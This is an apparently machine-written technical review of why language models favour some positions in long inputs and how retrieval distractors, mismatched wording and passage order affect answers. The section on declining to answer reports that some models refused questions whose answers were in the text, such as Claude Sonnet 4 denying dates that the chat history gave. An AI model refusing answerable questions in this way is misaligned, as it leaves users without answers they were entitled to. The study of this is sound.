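A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so its designers use a causal mask to block attention to later tokens. The mask lets the first token influence every other token directly, while the last token influences only itself. The advantage of early tokens compounds over layers because a token that attends to token 3 also receives information from tokens 1 and 2, which token 3 attended to in an earlier layer.

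A four-token text shows the effect. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. These are the percentages that each token contributes to the last token's final state:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, one layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Attention only, two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Attention only, three layers | 72 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
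| Half attention, half residual, three layers | 38 | 22 | 16 | 24 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift does not depend on equal shares. In a network made only of causally masked attention layers, with weights of limited size, the first token's contribution approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains. Real transformers do not behave this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem.

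The last row of the table points to the answer. In a real transformer, each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing it. This residual connection lets the last tokens carry their own information forward undiluted. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe layer t by the formula

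Rₜ = (1 − λₜ) I + λₜ Aₜ

Here Aₜ is the table of attention shares, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and λₜ is the weight of attention in that layer, between 0 and 1. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each token's total influence, and the bottom row of the product gives each token's influence on the next word. The last row of the table above, which uses λ = ½ in every layer, is lowest at token 3, so the curve is already U-shaped.

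Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, for this simplified network and under a mild condition on the attention shares, adding masked layers shifts influence towards the start, while strengthening residual connections shifts it towards the end. They also proved that, at unlimited depth, later tokens keep some influence if the λ values add up to a finite total. Otherwise, the first token still ends up with all the influence.

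They then compared the theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured each input token's influence by how much a small change to it affected the probability of the predicted word, mostly in texts of 256 tokens. They scored the gap between the predicted and measured curves from 0 (identical) to 1 (all the influence at opposite ends). The gap averaged 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with λ measured separately in each layer. For some models, the prediction also used attention patterns taken from the trained network, so the close fit does not come from the architecture alone.

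Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U-shape in untrained networks. A 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights gave the start and end of a 2,048-token input more influence than the middle. After training, the broad U remained but had sharp spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the joins. The model had apparently learned to respond to the start of a new document, wherever it came in the input.

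Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a U-shaped influence curve in the base version of Qwen3-8B, but a model of the same size had a spread of only 3.5 points in the English test of October 2026. The two tests used different inputs and perhaps different versions of the model, but the comparison suggests that a trained model can find facts in the middle even when the ends have much more influence. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues settle how influence relates to retrieval accuracy.

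Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each word position contributed to the prediction at each layer of four trained models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window over eight texts so that every word occupied every position. The last two positions accounted for 30 to 40% of the total contribution in the early layers and nearly all of it in the final layer. The first positions contributed little, and their share faded through the layers. The curves of contribution by position correlated at more than 0.99 across texts, even when the words were in random order, so they reflect the models more than the content.

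This measurement differs from the one behind the drift towards the start that Wu and colleagues proved, although the results look opposite. By the later layers, the last position contains information gathered from earlier words, and Rahimi and colleagues credit that information to the last position rather than to the words it came from. The final layer has to favour the last position, because the model predicts the next word from there. Ten words is also much shorter than 4,000 tokens, although a dip in the middle was more visible with windows of fifty words.

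### Encodings that favour nearby tokens

Attention scores alone do not reflect word order, so most transformers add a position encoding. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each token of distance. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a fact 600 tokens back would lose the 6-point lead it had in the earlier example. The more common method, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The slowest of its rotations is about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, or 23 degrees over 4,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues proved, for a simplified case that uses only this slowest rotation, that attention falls with distance, but much more gently than under ALiBi.

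Over many layers, this bias towards nearby tokens competes with the mask's bias towards early ones. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of an ALiBi-style penalty m in a network with t attention layers, the most influential token is about t / (eᵐ − 1) places back. With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.01, that is roughly 3,200 tokens, and doubling the number of layers doubles the distance. If the prompt is shorter than this distance, its start has the most influence. The curve of influence against position has a single peak, so in this analysis the mask and the encoding do not produce a U-shaped curve without the residual connection.

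Wu and colleagues checked the direction of these effects by training small attention-only networks on lists of eight labelled items, with the answer equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more. RoPE and the ALiBi-style penalty both weakened that preference, and the penalty weakened it more.

RoPE is not necessary for the U-shape before training. In Chowdhury's untrained Qwen2 model, removing it left the curve almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99. An untrained network's queries and keys are random, and rotating them leaves them random. The network can learn to use the rotations during training, so RoPE may still affect the curve in trained models.

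### What the training data rewards

Training may also teach a model to favour some positions. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first items. Training models to repeat only the last one to seven items produced better recall near the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks together, their recall of the full list became U-shaped.

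After the combined training, the Llama model still recalled nearly every item, but it began its answers with items from either end of the list. When repeating the whole list, T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, showed no preference for the start, while an older type of network that reads from left to right, as Llama does, showed a strong one. The preference for early items therefore seems to require both a task that covers the whole list and a model that reads in one direction.

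The experiment shows that a mixture of demands can create the curve. It does not show that ordinary training text has such a mixture, and its 64-noun input was very short. Wu and colleagues' small networks give some support to the idea that training data shapes the curve. With a position encoding, the networks developed a U-shaped curve when the training answers were always first or last, but not when the answers were spread evenly. The architecture may create an initial bias toward some positions, which training then strengthens or reduces. That would also fit Hunyuan-A13B, whose weakness in the middle shrank as it trained on more long documents.

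### Attention sinks

In many trained transformers, the first few tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention even when they mean little. Softmax makes each head distribute all of its attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant, and the first token is always available to receive it. Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the causal mask, because the first token is the only one visible to every other token. They cite experiments that made a block of opening tokens visible to the whole text, and sinks appeared on every token in the block.

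A sink takes attention that could have gone to the fact. If it takes half of the total, the relevant token's share in a 4,000-token text falls from 9% to below 5%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that such a fixed loss of attention does more harm in longer texts, where each useful token receives less to begin with.

To test whether sinks cause the advantage of early items, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks in their trained models. The advantage disappeared, and in the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, so did the U-shape. But recall of the whole list got worse, while recall of only the last few items hardly changed. The sinks therefore seem to help with long-range recall as well as cause bias, so removing them to fix the bias can also harm recall. The method was also imprecise, because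 it disrupted entire attention layers.

It is uncertain how much attention sinks explain position bias in RAG. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so a sink there does not directly favour the first retrieved passage.

### Subtracting the bias

If position adds a predictable amount to a passage's attention, one can measure that amount and remove it. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assumed that

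attention to a passage = its relevance + the bias of its position.

One study put the same dummy passage in each position, recorded the attention it received, and subtracted that from the attention to the real passage in that position. In Vicuna-7B, when the passage containing the answer was in the middle of twenty passages, it ranked among the top three by raw attention on only 21% of questions, compared with 68% by corrected attention. The raw attention apparently did reflect the passage's relevance, but position bias obscured it.

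Hsieh and colleagues then adjusted the attention in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers while it wrote its answer. They tested Vicuna-7B and another 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on real search queries and on SynthWiki, a set of invented biographies that the models could not have memorized. With twenty passages, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and questions | Gold passage 1st | 10th | 20th |
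|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, search queries | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, search queries | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy rose 8 to 15 points when the gold passage was in the middle, but the middle remained the worst position in three of the four rows. Vicuna also lost 5.5 points on search queries when the gold passage came first. If a good retriever usually puts that passage at the top, the correction could lower accuracy overall. It also needs an extra run of the model for each position and access to the model's internal attention. Vicuna and Tulu 2, both released in 2023, had far more position bias than most of the models tested in October 2026, so the same gains are unlikely today.

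### Training with the answer in different places

He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 90,000 examples of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, many with distractors from a search engine. In half of the examples, they shuffled the passages so that the one containing the answer was not always near the start. In 5% of the examples, no passage held the answer, and the model had to reply that it did not know. They also trained it to repeat the question and list the numbers of the relevant passages before answering.

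The trained model scored about 99% on a Chinese test of matching a summary to the right passage, at each of five passage positions from first to twentieth. When He and colleagues shuffled the first ten documents in a question-answering test, the model's score fell by 3.7 points, while other models' scores fell by up to 17.3.

Shuffling the passages explains only part of the improvement. When He and colleagues trained the model on the same data without the first two steps, its score on the matching test fell from 98.5% to 1.3%. Its question-answering score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell only from 44.6 to 37.8, and a model without any of this training scored 8.7. Most of the gain in question answering therefore came from practice with varied positions and difficult distractors, while the matching test depended on learning to name the passage.

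Asking models without this training to follow similar steps did not work reliably. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the matching test fell from 77.0% to 63.9%. The training took sixteen graphics processors, and it helped a larger 34-billion-parameter model much less on that test, raising its score from 35.3% to 50.4%. Ma and colleagues' later method needed far less data and computing, which makes this kind of repair practical for a firm that runs its own reader. Unlike attention correction, it adds no work when the model answers a question, except for any extra steps the model was trained to write out.

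### Sorting passages by attention

Attention sorting reorders the passages without changing the model. The model begins an answer, and software records how much attention each passage received. The software then moves the passages with the most attention to the end of the prompt, where many models use them best, and runs the model again. Repeating this several times can bring a buried passage to the end, but the model must process the whole prompt each time.

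Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether subtracting or dividing out the position bias would make one round enough. They estimated the bias from the passages in the prompt itself, on the assumption that nearly all of them were irrelevant, which avoids the extra runs with a dummy passage. The prompts contained about 166 SynthWiki passages, or 28,000 tokens. Average accuracy over 600 questions was:

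| Method | Llama 2 7B, 32,000-token version | Llama 2 7B, 64,000-token version |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round with bias correction | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

For the first model, one round of ordinary sorting already moved the gold passage almost to the end, so the correction gave no further improvement. The second model strongly favoured recent text. Correction raised its score by 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap between one round of sorting and five. Repeated sorting may help more because each round moves the gold passage closer to the end, where the model's attention is a better guide to relevance in the next round. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

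An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. It also tuned the correction on the same questions it used to score the method, so even the 8.7-point gain may be too high. Both models are based on Llama 2, from 2023. The results still suggest that, for a model that strongly favours the end of its input, one corrected sort is a poor substitute for several ordinary ones, though it takes less than half the computation.

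## Wording that does not match and passages that mislead

An attention head finds a fact by matching it against the question, which is easiest when the two use the same words. Old leases often say "determine" for "end" and "demise" for "lease", so the clause the property manager needs might read "The Tenant may determine this demise on ninety days' written notice". A question about ending the lease would share hardly any words with it. The café's lease, written in plain English, could match the question better and still be the wrong document. In recent models, both problems can lower accuracy more than a fact's poor position in the passage does.

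### Facts that share no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. In one item, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a remark that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Searching the text for "Helsinki" would turn up nothing. Answering requires the knowledge that Kiasma is in Helsinki and the inference that someone who lives next to it has been there.

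Each model first gets a base score, its accuracy in texts of 250 to 1,000 tokens. A high base score shows that the model can make these inferences, so a lower score in longer text comes from the added length. Modarressi and colleagues tested twelve models, and at 32,000 tokens ten of them scored less than half their base score. The project page for Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* added newer models up to July 2025. These are some of the accuracy percentages:

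| Model | Base score | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 94.4 | 86.1 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 57.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.1 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
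| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 9.5 |

At 4,000 tokens, as in the property manager's case, these models had already lost between 4 and 41 points. The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well it handles long inputs. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 both have million-token windows, but Llama 4 Maverick kept 85% of its base score only up to 2,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 did so up to 16,000.

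Modarressi and colleagues suggest that attention has more trouble in long text when there is no literal match between the question and the relevant passage. This is consistent with how attention is diluted across many tokens. If a weaker match cuts the relevant token's lead in attention score over the other tokens from 6 to 4, its share of attention in a 4,000-token text falls from 9% to about 1.3%.

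Written reasoning helps some models, though less as the text grows. Adobe Research ran reasoning models on the ten hardest pairs of question and needle:

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 74.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 73.9 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| o4-mini | 99.6 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning | 96.0 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
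| Llama 3.3 70B, no reasoning | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |

Asking Llama to reason first added 17.5 points at 4,000 tokens but only 1.2 at 32,000. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' proof that reasoning can use a buried fact only when some step gives it enough attention. The reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1 at every length above the base length.

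The best models have since improved greatly. Banerjee and colleagues adapted the test in October 2026, with texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 240,000 tokens. They put the main needle, such as the remark that Stuart is vegan, in the middle of the text. Elsewhere they added a sentence saying that brandade contains fish. When asked who cannot eat brandade, Gemini 3 Flash cited the main needle 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%. The open model GLM-5.2 cited it 78.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 26.1%.

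A model can use a sentence without citing it, so these rates may understate how often each model found the needle. The added sentence also makes the task easier than the original, since it repeats the word "brandade" and supplies one of the missing links. The needles express only two facts, one about a vegan and one about lactose intolerance. Still, the range from 26% to 99.5% among models in current use suggests that the choice of model matters a lot when the wording does not match.

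Small models do poorly even in short prompts when a question is worded differently from the passage that answers it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task, they scored about 86% and 85% at 4,000 tokens, and both stayed above 75% at 32,000. Testing these models only with questions that repeat the documents' wording would badly overestimate their reliability.

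One method adjusts the model's position encoding according to the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, but only to 29.1% at 32,000. LLMLingua-2 shortens the prompt before the model reads it, which can remove the answer. It lowered the score at 4,000 tokens to 29.8% and cut accuracy on the ordinary task from 86.4% to 56.2%.

Mismatched wording is a problem for the retriever too. For questions like the one about brandade, Banerjee and colleagues found that an embedding search had to return about a fifth of the text to be sure of including the evidence. That was about 1,900 characters in a text of 10,000, and more than 202,000 in a text of 1 million. The retriever may therefore fail to pass a clause about "determining the demise" to the reader model.

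### Degrees of similarity

NoLiMa tests only the extreme case, while Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested needles that ranged from a close match with the question to a loose one. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, but it published its code for others to check. The 18 models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, all of which have since been superseded.

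For filler, Chroma used essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham and, separately, a collection of research papers, and it wrote one question for each. The essay question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma checked that nothing in the filler answered the questions, then wrote eight possible needles for each question and measured their similarity to it with five embedding models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space, average similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. Chroma placed each needle at eleven positions in texts of eight lengths.

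In short texts, the stronger models found even the needles least similar to the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell for all needles, but faster for the less similar ones. Only the amount of filler changed, so the difficulty of the inference cannot account for the decline.

Chroma found no notable effect of position in this test, which fits the small spreads that Li and colleagues measured a year later. Position did matter in a different test, where a model had to copy out a series made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one odd word somewhere in it. Models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came near the start. Because the output in that test grows with the input, it measures sustained copying as well as reading, so it has little bearing on a one-line answer about a lease.

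Next, Chroma added distractors to a needle that closely matched its question. The needle gave a classmate's best tip, which was to write every week. Each of the four distractors had one detail wrong. One gave a professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, a third the advice of a high school classmate, and the last advice that the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. The drop grew with the length of the text, and some distractors caused a much larger drop than others. The café's lease similarly matches the warehouse's in nearly everything except the address.

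The filler had some unexpected effects. Among essays that often discuss writing, models found a needle about research software more easily than one about writing advice. Among the research papers, the choice of needle made hardly any difference, and Chroma drew no general conclusion from two topics. Chroma also shuffled the filler's sentences, expecting the needle to blend in better, but all 18 models did better with the shuffled text. Chroma did not find out why. Twenty short passages from different documents are choppier than one continuous lease, so a model might handle them better, but the evidence is weak because they are much less choppy than shuffled sentences.

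### The distractors that retrievers return

Someone who writes distractors by hand can make them as misleading as they like. To learn how misleading real search results are, Cuconasu and colleagues used a measure that Amiraz and colleagues had proposed, called the distracting effect. They gave a model the question and one passage without the answer, and told it to answer from the passage or else reply "NO-RESPONSE". For question q and passage p,

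distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

If a passage has a distracting effect of 0.9, the model would give an answer nine times in ten even though the passage doesn't contain one. Cuconasu and colleagues classed passages above 0.8 as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones.

They searched 27 million pieces of Wikipedia, each of up to 256 tokens, for answers to 500 questions from each of three public datasets. They used either a keyword search or an embedding model, with or without a reranker that reordered the top 25 results. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one hard distractor among the results:

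| Retriever | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 37.1 | 50.5 | 66.5 |
| Keyword search and reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| Embedding model | 49.8 | 62.8 | 76.1 |
| Embedding model and reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 76.1 |

The better retrievers returned more hard distractors. The reranker only reorders the same 25 passages, so its higher figures for the top five and ten mean it moved hard distractors up along with the right passages. This is expected because passages that a reranker scores as likely answers also tend to look like answers to a reader.

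How often hard distractors are retrieved depends on the questions. With the embedding model and reranker, 76% of questions in two of the datasets had a hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 45% in the third. The frequency also depends on the model reading the passages. These distracting effects were measured with Qwen 2.5 7B, and a stronger model would probably decline to answer from some of the same passages.

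To measure the harm, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen lists of five passages, with the gold passage in each position in turn. At first all the other passages were weak distractors. Then they made one of them a hard distractor, in third or fifth place. Accuracy was:

| Hard distractor | Gold passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
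| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, moving the gold passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points wherever the gold passage was, and the drop was larger when the distractor was fifth, next to the question, than when it was third. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved a hard distractor through a list with no gold passage, it was also most misleading at the two ends.

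### When more passages lower accuracy

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but also brings in more distractors. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where the harm outweighs the benefit. They used real Google queries and four reader models, the strongest being Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top forty passages contained the answer for 90% of questions with the embedding retriever e5, and for 73% with keyword search.

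When e5 retrieved the passages, every reader's accuracy rose at first as passages were added, then either fell sharply or levelled off. With keyword search, accuracy mostly kept rising or dipped slightly. Accuracy was below recall at every list length, so the readers missed some answers that were in the passages.

The formula for overall accuracy shows how retrieving more passages can lower it. Suppose that going from ten passages to forty raises recall from 85% to 90%, but the added distractors lower the reader's accuracy from 80% to 74% when the answer is present. If the reader is right 20% of the time when the answer is absent, overall accuracy falls from 71% to 68.6%. With a good retriever, accuracy starts to fall after fewer passages, because the first few contain most of the answers and the rest add little recall.

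Jin and colleagues then removed the effect of recall by always including one gold passage and adding more and more distractors. Accuracy generally fell as the list grew, and it fell more with distractors from e5 than with those from keyword search or with random passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

Newer models have shown a different pattern, on a different kind of question. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for the answers to 50 questions, each needing two to four facts from separate articles. They gave the reader between 4 and 200 chunks of 256 tokens. The last three columns are accuracy percentages:

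| Chunks | Tokens, roughly | All facts retrieved (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 6,400 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 | 12,800 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 25,600 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 51,200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |

None of the three models did worse with more chunks, although with 50 questions any one score could be off by about 14 points. Each increase in the number of chunks also raised the share of questions for which the search had found every fact, from 14% to 90% overall, and that gain could hide a considerable loss from distractors. The property manager needs only one clause, so once the retriever has found it, further passages can add little except other leases. Jin and colleagues' questions are therefore closer to this case, even though their models are much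 older.

### Does the order of the passages matter?

If a language model makes better use of passages in some positions than in others, it seems sensible to put the most promising passages in those positions. Jin and colleagues proposed placing the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list and the lowest-ranked in the middle. Six passages, numbered by rank, would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2, followed by the question. In tests with two retrievers, two sets of questions and two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B, this reordering consistently improved accuracy when there were many passages but made almost no difference when there were few.

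Cuconasu and colleagues found no such benefit. They compared the retriever's own order, the reverse of it, and a random order with two orders based on their tests of Qwen and the other readers. One put the highest-ranked passages where the reader had made the best use of a gold passage. The other put them where a hard distractor had done the least harm, since the highest-ranked passages also tend to be the most distracting. With the embedding model and reranker, accuracy was:

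| Reader and number of passages | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random | Best places for a gold passage | Safest places for a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, five | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ten | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
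| Llama 3.2 3B, ten | 64.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten | 68.5 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ten | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 74.3 |

No order in this table differed significantly from random, and only one did with the other retrievers. When Qwen read ten passages from the embedding model without the reranker, it scored 71.0% with the highest-ranked passages in the best positions and 68.9% with the passages in random order. Cuconasu and colleagues made 56 such comparisons, and at their 5% threshold chance alone would produce about three significant results, so this one is weak evidence that order matters.

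Their explanation is that gold passages and hard distractors both collect at the top of the ranking. Any rule that moves the top passages to a favoured position therefore moves both, and the gain from one cancels the loss from the other. Retriever quality mattered far more than passage order. With ten passages, Qwen scored about 55% with keyword search and about 71% with the embedding model and reranker, while changing the order shifted its score by at most 2.6 points with any one retriever.

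The largest model's results are weaker evidence about the effect of passage order than they appear. Llama 3.3 70B answered 72% of these datasets' questions correctly on average without any passages. Adding ten passages raised that by only about 3 points, so rearranging them could hardly matter. Qwen's results are more informative because it averaged only 44% without passages.

The results also show a small pattern that the significance tests do not detect. The retriever's order scored below random order in all eight rows, and reversing it raised accuracy in seven of them, by 1.3 points on average across the eight. The question came after the passages, so reversing the list puts the top result next to the question. The rows share the same questions, so they are not independent, but reversing a list is easy and an engineer could reasonably try it.

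The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cuconasu and colleagues used five or ten passages, a range where Jin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from reordering. Position can matter more in longer lists, as Liu and colleagues' tests showed. Long lists also include low-ranked passages that barely distract the model, and these can go in the middle with little loss. The baselines also differed. Jin and colleagues compared their order with the retriever's, which puts the second-best passage far from the question, while Cuconasu and colleagues compared theirs with a random order, which did slightly better than the retriever's. Part of Jin and colleagues' gain may come simply from moving a strong passage next to the question.

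The two studies reached different conclusions at different lengths, and the property manager's twenty passages fall between those lengths. Newer models also have smaller position spreads than Gemma 2 or Mistral Nemo, so reordering probably helps them less.

### Training a reader to ignore distractors

Reordering leaves the distractors in the prompt. Jin and colleagues also tried to make models more resistant to them, by training three models to answer correctly from a full list of retrieved passages, distractors included. The trained models beat ordinary chat versions of the same models on nine datasets not used in training. Some of that gain could come from practice at giving short answers, but the trained models' accuracy also held steadier as passages were added, which suggests that they had learned to deal with distractors.

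In a second version of the training, the model wrote a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before it answered. It learned to do this from examples written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The added step improved accuracy further but made the outputs longer.

Readers did better with retrievers similar to the one that supplied their training passages, whether that was keyword search or e5, but training on a mixture worked best for all the retrievers. Different retrievers evidently make different kinds of mistakes, so if a firm replaces its retriever, its specially trained reader may perform worse. Training with forty passages, the most that fitted in Gemma 2's context window, also worked better than training with ten or twenty, even when the reader later received fewer.

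### Declining to answer

A hard distractor is by definition a passage that usually leads the reader model to answer, even though the instructions explicitly allow it to decline. Allowing the model to decline is therefore not enough to prevent these answers, at least for a model like Qwen 2.5 7B.

In Chroma's tests with distractors, Claude models gave wrong answers least often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in particular tended to reply that they could find no answer. GPT models gave wrong answers most often and frequently sounded confident.

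Another of Chroma's tests showed that cautious models can fail to give answers that are in the text. Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and the gap remained with thinking mode on. It was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both.

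Plain accuracy scores a refusal and a wrong answer the same. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions about leases correctly. One declines to answer the other 20, while the second gives a wrong notice period for all 20. Both score 80%, but only the second will cost the firm money. A useful test has to count refusals and wrong answers separately and include questions that the passage doesn't answer.

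Banerjee and colleagues tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 50 questions about research papers, 12 of them unanswerable. Each question identified its paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. The models received either all eleven papers or a few paragraphs that a retriever had picked from them, and were told to reply "NA" if the text did not contain the answer.

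The models declined 13 to 18% of the answerable questions when given the full papers and 24 to 40% when given retrieved paragraphs. Over all 50 questions, the two approaches appeared to do equally well, because the models that declined more often also got more credit on the unanswerable questions. On the 38 answerable questions, every model scored 5 to 13 points higher with the full papers. These percentages represent few questions, since 13% of 38 is only five.

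Banerjee and colleagues describe the extra refusals as excessive, and for the user they are. But if the retriever missed the right paragraph, the fault was in the search, and the reader model's refusal was correct because the text it received held no answer. The property manager cannot tell from the reply alone whether the lease has no notice clause or the system failed to fetch it. If the reply stated that the retrieved passages do not mention a notice period and listed the documents they came from, the manager could at least see whether the Harbour Street lease was among them.

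Models also answer when they should perhaps decline. In the test on news articles, GPT-5 answered 58% of questions correctly when given four chunks, although the search had found all the necessary facts for only 14% of the questions. The rest of its correct answers must have drawn on partial evidence, memory or luck. These can raise the score on well-known news stories, but they are not a safe basis for answering questions about private documents, such as the notice period in a lease.

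## Answering from the fact once it is found

A reader model asked when a tenant who gives notice on 3 March can leave has to find "ninety days" in the passage and then count forward. This question tests reasoning as well as copying, whereas quoting the clause word for word requires only copying. Long inputs can harm the reasoning even when the model copies almost perfectly.

### Reciting the evidence and still answering wrongly

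Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured copying and answering on the same problems. They split each problem into the evidence needed to solve it and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two, with the evidence first. In one run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question, and it scored zero if its copy differed at all from the original. In a separate run, it only had to answer the question.

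There were four tasks. In the variable sums, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and here the evidence included worked steps. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, with the problem at the start of the prompt and the four options at the end. HumanEval asks for a short computer program. These are the percentages for two small open models:

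| Model and task | Recited, no filler | Recited, 7,500 tokens | Recited, 30,000 | Correct, no filler | Correct, 7,500 tokens | Correct, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
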